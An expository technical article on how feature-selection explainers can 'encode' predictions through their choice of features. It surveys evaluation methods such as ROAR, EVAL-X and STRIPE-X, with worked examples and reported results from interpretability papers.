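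The corollary also gives a quick way to show that a selector leaks, which is to find two inputs that agree on the features a mask shows but have different probabilities of receiving that mask. In the three-bit example, $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,0,0)$ both have $a = 1$, but the selector always shows $a$ for the first and never for the second, so it leaks. Showing that a selector doesn't leak is much harder, because one has to rule out every such pair.

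Ruling out both feature leakage and encoding is stricter than ruling out encoding alone. For example, the choice made by the selector driven by a random number reveals whether the hidden number was positive, which is feature leakage, but it reveals nothing about the label because the number is unrelated to it. Feature leakage therefore leads to label leakage only if the leaked values carry information about the label beyond what the shown values already reveal. A selector that reads only the input and has no feature leakage cannot encode, since it could get extra information about the label only from the hidden features.

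The strict condition has an awkward consequence when the selector may show only one feature. Let $p_i(x_i)$ be the probability of showing feature $i$, which may depend only on that feature's own value. The selector must show something, so for every input

$$p_1(x_1) + p_2(x_2) + \dots + p_d(x_d) = 1.$$

If only $x_1$ changes, the other terms stay the same, so $p_1$ must stay the same too. If every combination of feature values can occur, this applies to each feature, so none of the probabilities can depend on the input and the selector has to choose blindly. Oosterhuis and colleagues concede that this looks counter-intuitive but regard it as an inevitable result of selecting without leakage. Their own procedure starts with a blind choice, then uses the values of the selected features to choose more.

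### An empty patch

The height and hair colour examples are easy to classify as encoding. The following case, which comes from neither paper, is less clear. A photograph has two patches, and each contains a dog with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The label is 1 if either patch contains a dog. The selector may show only one patch, and it follows a rule that most people would find reasonable: it shows patch 1 if that patch has a dog, patch 2 if only patch 2 has a dog, and patch 1 if neither does.

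| Patch 1 | Patch 2 | What the selector shows | Label | P(y = 1) from the shown value alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | dog | patch 1, dog | 1 | 1 |
| dog | empty | patch 1, dog | 1 | 1 |
| empty | dog | patch 2, dog | 1 | 1 |
| empty | empty | patch 1, empty | 0 | 1/2 |

When the selector shows a patch with a dog, the patch's value determines the label, so the selection has nothing further to encode. When patch 1 is empty, patch 2 still has an even chance of containing a dog, so the value alone gives $P(y=1) = 1/2$. But the selector shows an empty patch 1 only when patch 2 is also empty, so the probability given the selection is 0. This happens in one explanation in four, and the definition requires only that it happen with positive probability, so this selector encodes.

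The third row contains feature leakage without label leakage. A dog in patch 2 is enough to determine the label, and all we learn from the choice of patch 2 is that patch 1 was empty.

Calling this encoding may seem unfair, since any single patch will be empty if there is no dog, and showing one seems natural. The alternatives within the same budget are worse. If a fixed rule that always shows one patch and doesn't encode shows patch 1 when both patches are empty, it must also show patch 1 when only patch 2 contains a dog. Otherwise, the choice would give the label away. Pointing to an empty patch in a photo of a dog isn't an improvement. Showing no patch when there is no dog wouldn't help either. With no patch to look at, a reader would put the chance of a dog at 3/4, but the selection would reveal that there was none.

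The reply is that the explanation hides some of the evidence that determined the label. The photo has no dog because both patches are empty, but the reader sees only one of them. A reader who took the explanation at face value might conclude that an empty patch 1 means no dog, and would be wrong about half of all photos with an empty patch 1. Puli and colleagues make the same argument with a version of the three-bit example in which the label always equals the relevant bit. Let $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. When $c = 0$, the explanation is "$b = 1$" and the label is 1. If $c$ changes to 1, the explanation becomes "$a = 0$" and the label becomes 0, although $a$ and $b$ are unchanged. Readers might wrongly conclude that the hidden inputs are irrelevant, or they might notice the switch and be unable to explain it.

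Readers who know the dog selector's rule aren't misled. If the selector always shows a dog when there is one, they can correctly infer from an empty patch that there is no dog. But they have to trust the selector about patch 2, because nothing in the explanation lets them check what it contains. The inference also requires a rule that somebody can write down. A trained selector doesn't come with one, and a predictor trained alongside it can learn a rule that no reader knows.

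Much of the conflict also comes from limiting the selector to one patch. If it may show both patches when both are empty, the encoding disappears, and the average number of patches shown per photo rises from 1 to 1.25. To remove the feature leakage too, the selector has to show patch 1 first, stop if it has a dog, and otherwise show patch 2 as well, which raises the average to 1.5. So the definition still allows sensible explanations of this photo, though it excludes some very short ones.

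The definition doesn't distinguish degrees of encoding. A selector counts as encoding whether it shifts the label's probability from 0.7 to 0.701 or from 0.5 to 0. The empty patch produces a large shift, but trained selectors on real data will probably show some dependence in most cases, so the size of the dependence matters. Puli and colleagues use a separate measure for it.

### Selecting from a predicted label

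Hsia and colleagues use "encode" more loosely, for highlights that convey the predicted label but offer nothing one could reasonably call an explanation. In their account, the selector alone classifies the input, and the predictor only reads off the result. They give no statistical definition, and their usage covers a somewhat different set of cases.

The three-bit selector encodes under the formal definition even though it hasn't classified anything. It reads only $c$, which on its own is useless for predicting the label. Another selector might predict that a review is positive and then look for a sentence that makes this clear, such as a plain statement that the reviewer loved the film. Its selection depends on a predicted label, but the shown values already determine the label, so the selection adds no information about it.

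The looser notion does cover a problem that the formal definition leaves out. Suppose the selector used the review's length to recognise it as positive, then displayed the conclusive sentence. The explanation doesn't encode, and a reader can rely on it as evidence about the review, but it misstates how the selector reached its answer. Puli and colleagues argue that encoding explanations are unfaithful to the process that made them, because hidden inputs controlled the choice. But an explanation can also be unfaithful without encoding, as this one is.

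### Explanations computed for one class

The selectors discussed so far read only the input. Many popular explainers also take a class as an argument and score every feature for that class, and the reader sees the top few percent. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call a method class-dependent if its scores for the same input can change with the chosen class. LIME, SHAP (which divides the credit for a prediction among the features) and Grad-CAM (which makes heat maps for image classifiers) are all class-dependent.

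A problem arises when the class is the true label, because the explainer then has information that the input may not contain. Jethani and colleagues prove this with a two-feature example. The first feature $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the second is always 1/2, and the label is 1 with a probability equal to their average. The explainer shows $x_1$ when it makes the true label more likely and shows the constant feature otherwise. If $x_1 = 0.2$, the full input gives label 1 a probability of 0.35. When the label is 1, the explainer hides $x_1$, and the reader's estimate rises to 0.5. When the label is 0, the explainer shows $x_1$, and the reader gives label 0 a probability of 0.65, the same as with the full input. The explanation never gives the true label a lower probability than the full input does and sometimes gives it a higher one, so on average it predicts the label better.

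An explainer that reads only the input can't add information about the label, by the data processing inequality. Encoding moves information out of the hidden features, so a selector that encodes can at best match the accuracy of the full input. An explainer that has seen the true label can exceed that accuracy.

In a medical setting the effect could be serious. Jethani and colleagues imagine a discharge summary saying that the patient "denies chest pain". The risk of readmission is 55%, but if the highlights leave out "denies", it appears to be 80%. They tested seven class-dependent methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge summaries, supplying the true label each time. On all three datasets, many of the methods scored better with a subset of the features than with all of them. Errors in the scoring model could account for some of this improvement. Methods that can't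 leak the true label also scored slightly better with a subset in two cases, but the improvement was smaller, which suggests that leakage explains most of the difference.

The obvious repair is to use the predicted class, which is computed from the input. The explanation can then no longer beat the full input on average, but it can still overstate the prediction for a particular case. For a proof, Jethani and colleagues construct data with two binary features, the second of which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Class 1 is certain when the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, and has probability 1/2 otherwise. For an input where both are 1, showing only the first raises the apparent probability of class 1 from 0.5 to 0.75. A selector that always showed the first feature would have the same effect, even though it can't encode. An explanation that doesn't encode gives the right probability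 on average over all the inputs that receive it, but not necessarily for each input.

As an alternative, Jethani and colleagues propose distribution-aware methods, which look at the probabilities of all classes together. These prefer features that keep the divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y \mid x)\,\|\,P(y \mid x_v)\big)$$

small, where the KL divergence measures how far the prediction from the shown features departs from the prediction given everything. For a patient with a 52% risk of death, such a method should highlight both alarming and reassuring notes. A class-dependent method may show only the alarming ones. Their own two versions, SHAP-KL and the faster FastSHAP-KL, score each feature by how much it reduces this divergence when added to different sets of other features.

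The results with predicted classes were mixed. The table gives the average log-probability of the true label as more of the top features become visible, so values closer to zero are better.

| Data | Best distribution-aware method | Best class-dependent method |
|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | REAL-X, −0.068 | Grad-CAM, −0.069 |
| Retinal photographs | FastSHAP-KL, −1.400 | Integrated Gradients, −1.443 |
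| Discharge summaries | SHAP-KL, −0.618 | LIME and SHAP-S, −0.614 |

The gap between the best methods is larger than the statistical uncertainty only on the retinal photographs. Jethani and colleagues point out that their methods don't optimise this score directly. They also consider class-dependent methods appropriate when the class is the same for every input, as when chemists want to know which parts of a molecule make it more likely to stop a bacterium from growing.

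However, considering the whole distribution doesn't prevent encoding. In the three-bit example, if the explanation may contain only one bit, the selector that hides $c$ achieves the lowest possible average divergence.

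## Evaluators trained on random masks

Scoring explanations without rewarding encoding requires a model of $P(y \mid x_v = a)$, the prediction supported by the shown values alone. Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, a way to train such a model, in the same 2021 paper that reported the one-pixel digits.

### How retraining learns the code

ROAR's retraining gives a model practice with missing pixels, but that practice comes from the explainer's own masks. If the test keeps the selected features and hides the rest, the best retrained model outputs the same thing as the best predictor in joint training,

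$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\ \text{selector chose } v),$$

which includes whatever the selector's choice reveals. If a selector shows a corner pixel only for 3s, the retrained model learns to answer "3" whenever that pixel is visible, and more data or a larger network would only make it learn this more reliably. In ROAR itself, which hides the selected features, the holes carry the same information.

The original classifier can't have learned the selector's code, but it wasn't trained on incomplete inputs. The test needs a model that was trained on incomplete inputs but never on this selector's choices.

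### Hiding features by coin flip

EVAL-X gets such a model by choosing the training masks at random:

1. Take a training input $x$ and its true label $y$.
2. Flip a fair coin for each feature, ignoring the input and the label, to get a random mask $r$.
3. Replace every hidden feature with a marker that no real value can match.
4. Adjust the evaluator so that it gives $y$ a higher probability, then repeat with other inputs and new coin flips.
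5. When training is finished, apply an explainer's masks to the test inputs and measure how well the evaluator predicts the labels.

In the notation used for joint training, the evaluator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\log q_{\text{eval}}(y \mid m(x,r))\right].$$

With $d$ features, every mask has the same probability, $2^{-d}$. Because the coin flips are independent of $x$ and $y$, the objective is a plain average over all subsets $R$ of the features:

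$$\frac{1}{2^d}\sum_{R} \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\log q_{\text{eval}}(y \mid x_R)\right].$$

Each term is largest when the evaluator outputs $P(y \mid x_R)$, and a flexible enough model can maximise them all at once because it can identify the subset from the markers. During training, the markers carry no information about the label. The corner pixel, for example, is visible for about half of the 3s and half of the 8s, so its visibility doesn't help distinguish them. If a selector later shows that pixel only for 3s, the evaluator still bases its prediction on the pixel's colour. In the three-bit example, a retrained model given $a$ would assign the matching label a probability of 0.9, while an ideal EVAL-X model assigns it 0.7.

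One evaluator can score any number of explainers, whereas ROAR has to train new models for each. But EVAL-X, like ROAR, doesn't use the classifier that someone may have wanted to explain. Hsia and colleagues describe it as less about explaining a model than about justifying the label.

Real training may not reach the optimum, so Jethani and colleagues checked their evaluator, EVAL-X, on their synthetic datasets. These have eleven features, and they trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets. They compared EVAL-X with these models by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. EVAL-X gave lower values throughout, by at most 0.027. That was enough to reverse the order of L2X and INVASE on one dataset, but their proposed method, REAL-X, came first either way.

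This check provides little evidence about images. When a coin flip decides whether each pixel is shown, about 392 of 784 pixels are visible, with a standard deviation of 14, so a mask with only one visible pixel will never come up in training. The proof gives every subset equal weight, but a real evaluator has to extrapolate when it scores a very short explanation. Puli and colleagues describe a version that draws masks at random only from the selections an explainer can produce. This trains the evaluator on the kinds of masks it will have to score, and the masks still can't encode the answer because they are drawn without looking at the input.

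### Training a selector with REAL-X

REAL-X uses the same idea to produce explanations. Its predictor trains on coin-flip masks, exactly as the evaluator does, while its selector maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim q_{\text{sel}}(s \mid x)}\left[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda \lVert s \rVert_0\right],$$

where $\lVert s \rVert_0$ is the number of features shown. This is the joint-training objective again, except that the predictor never learns from the selector's masks. If the selector starts to show a corner pixel for 3s, the predictor doesn't adjust, so the choice earns nothing. The selector can raise its score only by showing values that the predictor already finds informative. Training the predictor to completion before starting on the selector gave nearly the same results as training them side by side.

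For comparison, Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, the joint-training baseline mentioned earlier. It uses the same penalty and optimisation technique as REAL-X, so any difference between the two should come from how the predictor trains. On MNIST, they compared the accuracy of each method's own predictor with that of EVAL-X on the same selections:

| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
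| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X fell almost to chance, as expected for a one-pixel code. For INVASE and BASE-X, part of the drop may have occurred because the evaluator was trained on few such masks. REAL-X also lost 7.1 points, although its predictor and the evaluator were trained on the same objective and would agree if both had reached the optimum. Its selector may have learned to choose pixels for which its own predictor's errors happened to produce the right answer, and a separately trained model would not make the same errors.

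On the three synthetic datasets, REAL-X selected the control-flow feature for every input, while L2X and INVASE often missed it. BASE-X selected it for 35%, 25% and 27% of inputs. REAL-X also included more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7%, 6.3% and 2.6% of its selections, compared with 1.3%, 3.1% and 1.1% for INVASE. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to a predictor that has to handle random selections.

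The accuracy comparison was much less revealing here than on MNIST. On the first dataset, INVASE's accuracy fell from 71.3% with its own predictor to 66.8% under EVAL-X. L2X omitted the control-flow feature for three-quarters of the inputs, but looking for a sharp drop in accuracy would not have caught this, because its accuracy rose from 67.1% to 68.4%.

The medical test used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them from patients with an enlarged heart. The methods selected square patches of each image. A classifier given the whole image was 78.0% accurate. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. INVASE's accuracy under EVAL-X was 52.3%, so all three were close to chance, while REAL-X did better.

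Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 of the test images, with ties allowed. They saw the selections in random order and judged whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. REAL-X tended to select patches around the margins of the heart, where a radiologist would look. The ranking is good evidence that experts found its selections useful, but a radiologist would rank an outline of the heart highly whether or not the predictor relied on it.

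Jethani and colleagues also warn against trying to fix a joint method by choosing the settings that score best on EVAL-X. The best solution to the joint objective encodes the prediction in the explanation, so this can work only when training does not reach that solution.

### Attacks on film reviews

Hsia and colleagues tried to beat EVAL-X on the film reviews in ERASER. Jethani and colleagues had not specified how large a drop in accuracy indicates encoding, so Hsia and colleagues set the cutoff at 10%. They then built explanations using no information from the classifier except its predicted label.

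One attack counts how often each word occurs in positive and in negative training reviews. For a new review, it gets the classifier's prediction, then shows the $k$ words in the review with the highest likelihood ratio, which is a word's frequency under the predicted label divided by its frequency under the other label. A reader with a fixed code book can recover the predicted label from these words every time, and so matches the classifier's 92.5% accuracy.

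| Words shown | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

EVAL-X detects the attack at one and five words. It does not detect it at ten words, where the drop is 8.8 points, just under the cutoff, although scores at this length varied by about five points between evaluators trained with different random seeds. With a five-point cutoff, EVAL-X would have detected the attack at ten words but not at twenty.

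The other attack uses the evaluator. An attacker who has its weights can try the words of a review one at a time and show only a word that makes the evaluator output the predicted label. The evaluator's accuracy then equals the classifier's. An attacker without the weights can train copies of the evaluator on the same data. Hsia and colleagues trained four copies and took a majority vote. With one word, the attack's accuracy was 89.0% and EVAL-X's was 84.0%. EVAL-X exposed the attack at ten words, where the figures were 92.5% and 80.0%, but at a hundred words the drop was only 1.5 points. So EVAL-X may expose a one-feature code that developed without reference to it, as L2X's did, but miss one chosen using EVAL-X or copies of it.

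Whether the likelihood-ratio attack defeats the purpose of the score is less clear. A word that is ten times as common in positive reviews is evidence that a review is positive, whoever picks it. The evaluator reaches 92.4% from a hundred such words by using their values, which is what EVAL-X is meant to reward. The ten-word result is more troubling. A reader who knows the selection rule gets 92.5% from the same words that give the evaluator 83.7%. If the evaluator is accurate, the choice of words therefore adds information, and the explanation is encoding under the formal definition. The lower EVAL-X score reflects this difference but still passed the cutoff.

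### What the best score guarantees

To address gaming, Puli and colleagues defined two levels of sensitivity for scores. A score weakly detects encoding if the explanations with the highest possible score never encode. It strongly detects encoding if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one. Strong detection lets a user compare any two explainers, while weak detection helps only someone who can reach the top score.

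They write the EVAL-X score as an average log-probability, with $v = e(x)$:

$$\text{EVAL-X}(q,e) = \mathbb{E}_{q(y,x)}\left[\log P(y \mid x_v)\right].$$

Showing every feature achieves the maximum, so we can ask how far any other explanation falls short of it. The gap is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y \mid x)\,\|\,P(y \mid x_v)\big)\right],$$

which is zero only if the shown values support the same prediction as the whole input for almost every input. Suppose this holds, and consider all the inputs that receive the explanation $(v,a)$. Each of them has $P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x_v = a)$. Averaging the left side over these inputs gives $P(y \mid x_v = a,\ \text{selector chose } v)$, while the right side stays the same. The two predictions are therefore equal, and the explanation doesn't encode. EVAL-X is a weak detector.

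The theorem is consistent with the attacks because its conditions did not hold in Hsia and colleagues' experiments. They reported accuracy and AUROC rather than log-probability and fixed the number of words, and their evaluators were trained models with errors to exploit. Puli and colleagues show how large the effect of such errors can be with an example in which the label depends on two bits and two other features are pure noise. A badly fitted evaluator predicts 1 whenever it sees only the first noise feature and 0 whenever it sees only the second. A selector that shows the first when the label is 1 and the second when it is 0 gets a perfect score, although it would do no better than chance with an exact evaluator.

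### What a length limit does

The other condition fails in ordinary use, because people want short explanations. In the three-bit example, the encoding selector shows the bit that the label follows and hides $c$, which decides which bit that is. An exact evaluator gives the matching label a probability of 0.7, but the match occurs 90% of the time, so the average score is

$$0.9 \ln 0.7 + 0.1 \ln 0.3 \approx -0.441.$$

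| Explanation | Encodes? | EVAL-X score | Evaluator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the relevant bit | no | −0.325 | 90% |
| relevant bit only | yes | −0.441 | 90% |
| always $a$ | no | −0.611 | 70% |
| always $c$ | no | −0.693 | 50% |

Without a limit on explanation size, the honest two-bit explanation scores highest, as the theorem guarantees. With a one-bit limit, the encoding selector scores highest. Puli and colleagues compare the options for each input to prove that no other one-bit selector can do better. When the label follows $a$, showing $a$ scores −0.441 and showing $c$ scores −0.693. Showing $b$ scores −0.441 if it equals $a$ and −1.119 if it doesn't. The encoding explanation also outscores both honest one-bit explanations in the table, so EVAL-X isn't a strong detector.

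The evaluator's underconfidence doesn't reduce its accuracy. It picks the right label 90% of the time, which is the best possible accuracy with the whole input. The loss shows up only in the log-probability. A predictor that took the selector's rule into account would score −0.325 on the same explanations, 0.116 higher than the evaluator. A comparison of accuracies, like the one Hsia and colleagues used, would miss this even with an exact evaluator and a cutoff of zero.

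A penalty on length can have the same effect as a strict limit. In this example, adding $c$ to the relevant bit raises the score by 0.116, so an optimal REAL-X selector shows both bits only if the penalty per bit is below 0.116. If the penalty is between 0.116 and 0.252, the selector shows only the relevant bit, and it encodes. Above 0.252, it shows nothing. Training the predictor independently removes the reward for an arbitrary code such as a corner pixel, but the selector can still omit a control-flow feature when the penalty for showing it exceeds the gain in score. Puli and colleagues later found that REAL-X did this when it could show only one feature.

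### The verdict on ROAR and FRESH

Puli and colleagues use the same three bits to show that ROAR isn't even a weak detector. ROAR gives its best score when the features left after removal can't predict the label. When $c = 1$, the encoding selector shows $a$, and ROAR removes it. The label follows $a$, which is independent of the remaining $b$ and $c$. The same argument applies to $b$ when $c = 0$. Seeing which bit is missing reveals $c$, but $c$ alone doesn't help predict the label. A retrained model can therefore do no better than guess, and ROAR gives an encoding explanation the highest possible score.

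They reach the same verdict on FRESH, which they describe as removing the selected features and predicting from what remains. The original paper has it the other way round. As Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, set it out, FRESH works in three stages:

1. Train a classifier on complete texts and use it to score the importance of each word, for example by attention.
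2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the passage with the highest total, and discard the rest.
3. Train a new classifier only on the extracted text, and test it only on extracted text.

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) uses FRESH to compare explainers and also trains the final classifier only on the extracted words. High accuracy then counts in the explainer's favour. On Yelp reviews, the classifier trained on one explainer's extracts had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 97.1, compared with 96.9 for the full text.

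Puli and colleagues' proof covers a reversed version of FRESH, but the published version also gives an encoding explanation its best possible score. In the three-bit example, a classifier trained on the encoding selector's explanations always receives the relevant bit and is right 90% of the time, as it would be with the full input. It doesn't need to identify whether the bit is $a$ or $b$.

Jain and colleagues also call their extracts faithful by construction, but note that the importance scores need not be faithful. Their selector doesn't adapt to the final classifier, so the two can't jointly learn a code, but the classifier still trains on the selector's output. EVAL-X is independent in a stricter sense, because its scoring model has never trained on the selector's choices.

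Puli and colleagues also compared ROAR and EVAL-X on pictures with four patches. The colour of one patch determines whether the label, cat or dog, comes from the animal in the upper right or the lower right. Higher scores are better in both columns.

| Explanation | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and relevant animal | no | 0.69 | −0.34 |
| Always the lower right patch | no | 0.59 | −0.61 |
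| Position-based | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 |
| Prediction-based | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 |
| Relevant animal only | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 |

ROAR can't distinguish two of the encoding explanations from the best honest one, but it gives the position-based code a low score, as expected when the location of the removed pixels reveals the label. EVAL-X ranks the best honest explanation first, but it ranks two encoding explanations above the honest one that always shows the same patch.

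### Recent use and criticism

Training on masks is still easily confused with training on masks that are independent of the images. *From Pixels to Perception* (2025), which proposes a method for selecting groups of pixels, tests faithfulness by adding or blacking out the most important pixels step by step. It argues that retraining is unnecessary because every method in the comparison has already trained on masked pixels. That answers the objection about unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't rule out encoding unless the masks were independent, since a predictor trained on its own selector's masks may have learned to decode the answer from them.

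In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) accept that REAL-X avoids the problem with control-flow features, which they call switch features, but object that its predictor has to handle too many subsets of features. One of their experiments used 100 genes, which have about $10^{30}$ subsets, and the dataset had only 572 patients. They prefer to train the selector and predictor jointly and to replace hidden values with random draws from the data, so the predictor has no fixed marker to exploit.

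The analysis also explains why INVASE showed the control-flow feature for some inputs but not others in the earlier results. A joint method can hide the feature whenever it is positive and show it whenever it is negative. The predictor can then treat the marker for a hidden feature as "positive", with no loss of accuracy. A selector can therefore omit the feature for at least the share of inputs that have its more common sign, which is half in these datasets. Over 20 runs, INVASE identified the control-flow feature about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%, while REAL-X and Hide&Seek both had a median of 100%.

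REAL-X did worse at finding the other features. Ellinson and colleagues used the same formulas to generate labels from real credit-card records, whose features are highly correlated. On the three datasets with a switch, REAL-X found 63%, 79% and 48% of the relevant features, against 58%, 80% and 73% for INVASE and 87%, 96% and 87% for Hide&Seek. On two of the three datasets without a switch, REAL-X found 49% and 63%, against 100% and 98% for INVASE. These figures come from the designers of a rival method, but they fit the objection that it is hard to train one predictor on every subset of features.

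## Adding a penalty for encoding

With a limit of one bit, EVAL-X puts the encoding selector from the three-bit example at the top of its ranking. Puli and colleagues try to correct this by measuring how much the selector's choice reveals about the label and subtracting that from the score. They call the result STRIPE-X, for "strongly information-penalized evaluator":

$$\text{STRIPE-X}_\alpha(q,e) = \text{EVAL-X}(q,e) - \alpha\,\phi_q(e).$$

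The weight $\alpha$ is a positive number that the user picks. (Earlier, the same letter stood for a fidelity score in general.) The penalty $\phi_q(e)$, called ENCODE-METER, is

$$\phi_q(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(v,a)}\left[I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v = a)\right],$$

where $E_v$ again marks whether the selector chooses the mask $v$. To compute the penalty for one explanation, take all the inputs that share the shown values, including those that would get a different mask. Then ask how much it would help, in predicting their labels, to learn whether the selector chose $v$. ENCODE-METER averages this over the explanations the selector gives, and it is zero exactly when the selector doesn't encode.

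### The three bits with a penalty

When the explanation shows $a$, learning the selector's choice changes the probability that $y$ matches it from 0.7 to 0.9 or 0.5, with equal chances. Writing $H(p)$ for the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$, the mutual information is

$$H(0.7) - \tfrac12\left[H(0.9) + H(0.5)\right] \approx 0.611 - \tfrac12(0.325 + 0.693) \approx 0.102$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The calculation for $b$ is the same, so ENCODE-METER is 0.102.

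| Explanation | ENCODE-METER | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the relevant bit | 0 | −0.325 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| relevant bit only | 0.102 | −0.441 | −0.645 | −2.476 |
| always $a$ | 0 | −0.611 | −0.611 | −0.611 |
| always $c$ | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

The encoding selector drops below "always $a$" once $\alpha$ passes about 1.7, and below "always $c$" at about 2.5. Puli and colleagues used $\alpha = 20$ in all their experiments.

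The bottom row also gives a threshold for detecting encoding. Since $c$ alone doesn't help predict the label, the evaluator predicts the base rate and scores $-H(y)$, which is −0.693 here. A selector that doesn't encode can't score lower, because the values it shows are at worst uninformative. If the models behind the score are exact, a score below $-H(y)$ therefore proves encoding, whatever the weight. A higher score doesn't rule out encoding, since the encoding selector still scores above the threshold at $\alpha = 2$.

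### Estimating the penalty

Mutual information is symmetric, so Puli and colleagues can turn the question round. They measure how much the label reveals about the selector's choice:

$$\phi_q(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(v,a)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(y \mid x_v = a)}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(E_v \mid x_v = a, y)\,\|\,P(E_v \mid x_v = a)\big)\right].$$

Suppose the explanation shows $a = 1$. Before we know the label, the selector has an even chance of choosing $a$. If the label is 1, the chance rises to 0.64, and if the label is 0, it falls to 0.17. The two divergences are 0.041 and 0.243, and weighting them by 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.102 again.

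On real data the procedure runs as follows:

1. Train an evaluator on random masks, as for EVAL-X.
2. Train a classifier to predict which mask the selector chose. Its input is a set of shown values plus an extra slot, which contains either the true label or a blank.
3. For each explanation in the test set, draw labels from the evaluator and compare the classifier's output with the label in the slot against its output with the slot blank.
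4. Average the divergences, multiply by $\alpha$ and subtract the result from the EVAL-X score.

Step 3 uses labels from the evaluator instead of the true labels. ENCODE-METER concerns all inputs with the same shown values, but the true labels of inputs that received an explanation already reflect the selector's choice.

Step 2 loses one advantage of EVAL-X because every explainer now needs its own classifier. Puli and colleagues describe an alternative in which a generative model fills in the hidden features from the shown values and a label. Running the selector on the completed inputs then shows how often it picks the same mask. One generative model can serve many explainers, but its completions have to be realistic.

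A poor estimate can make the penalty too low or too high. If the classifier never learns to use the label slot, its two outputs are identical, so the estimated penalty is zero and an encoding selector goes unpenalized. If the classifier overfits, the estimate shows dependence where there is none, and a large weight magnifies the error. At $\alpha = 20$, an error of 0.004 nats would push "always $a$" below the threshold and wrongly mark it as encoding. A smaller weight reduces that risk, but Puli and colleagues acknowledge that it lets some encoding explanations keep good scores.

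The penalty can sometimes compensate for a bad evaluator. For example, the earlier selector got a perfect EVAL-X score by exploiting an evaluator's errors about two noise features. An accurate selection classifier would still detect that the selector's choice follows the label exactly. ENCODE-METER would be 0.693, and at $\alpha = 20$ the score would fall from 0 to about −13.9.

### How large the weight must be

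Puli and colleagues describe STRIPE-X as a strong detector of encoding. Their Theorem 2 states that if $H(y)$ and $H(y \mid x)$ are finite, then for any encoding explanation $e$ and any non-encoding explanation $e'$ there is an $\alpha^*$ such that, for all $\alpha > \alpha^*$,

$$\text{STRIPE-X}_\alpha(q, e') > \text{STRIPE-X}_\alpha(q, e).$$

The proof uses the threshold. No explanation has an EVAL-X score above $-H(y \mid x)$. Subtracting more than $I(y;x) = H(y) - H(y \mid x)$ therefore takes any score below $-H(y)$, and non-encoding explanations never fall that low. Since $\phi_q(e)$ is positive for an encoding selector, any weight above

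$$\frac{I(y;x)}{\phi_q(e)}$$

is enough. In the three-bit example this comes to 3.6, somewhat more than the 2.5 that the selector actually needs.

The theorem guarantees a suitable weight for each pair of explanations, but strong detection requires one score, with one weight, that ranks every pair correctly. In the proof, the weight depends only on the encoding explanation, and it grows without limit as $\phi_q(e)$ approaches zero. If the inputs can take only finitely many values, there are finitely many selectors, so some weight works for all of them. But finding it requires knowing the smallest positive value of ENCODE-METER that any selector could have.

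A counterexample for a fixed weight takes only a small change to the three bits. (This example and the next are not from the paper, so the arithmetic needs checking.) Add ten irrelevant fair bits to the input. Let the selector show everything unless all ten are 1, and in that case use the old encoding rule, which shows $a$ or $b$ and hides $c$. This selector encodes on 1 input in 1,024, which is enough for the definition. Its EVAL-X score is

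$$\tfrac{1023}{1024}(-0.3251) + \tfrac{1}{1024}(-0.4414) \approx -0.3252.$$

The penalty is tiny for two reasons. The encoding explanations make up only 1/1,024 of the average. Within each of them, the chance that the selector would choose that mask, given only the shown value, is 1/2,048, so learning whether it did reveals very little on average. ENCODE-METER is therefore about 0.00000006. At $\alpha = 20$ the selector's score stays at −0.325, far above the −0.693 of the non-encoding selector that always shows $c$. Ranking the non-encoding selector higher would take a weight of about 6.6 million. If a continuous noise feature replaces the ten bits, the exception can be made arbitrarily rare, so no fixed weight works for every selector.

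*Demystifying Encoding*, an earlier abstract of the same work by Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, required only that non-encoding explanations score at least as high as encoding ones. The counterexample fails that condition too.

The ranking is arguably sensible, because an explanation that shows everything 99.9% of the time is more useful than one that always shows a worthless bit. A definition that requires the opposite order may be too strict. But a selector can also keep the penalty low while encoding on every input.

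Suppose the input contains eight copies of $a$, eight copies of $b$, the bit $c$ and three irrelevant fair bits. The selector shows one copy of $a$ when $c = 1$ and one copy of $b$ when $c = 0$, and the three irrelevant bits determine which copy. A predictor that uses this rule can still recover $c$ from every explanation, and its average log-probability is still 0.116 higher than the evaluator's. However, the selector now spreads its choices over sixteen masks, and ENCODE-METER tests one mask at a time. Each mask is chosen rarely, so whether it was chosen carries little information. ENCODE-METER falls from 0.102 to 0.0077, and the score at $\alpha = 20$ is −0.595, which is higher than the −0.611 of the honest selector that always shows the same copy of $a$.

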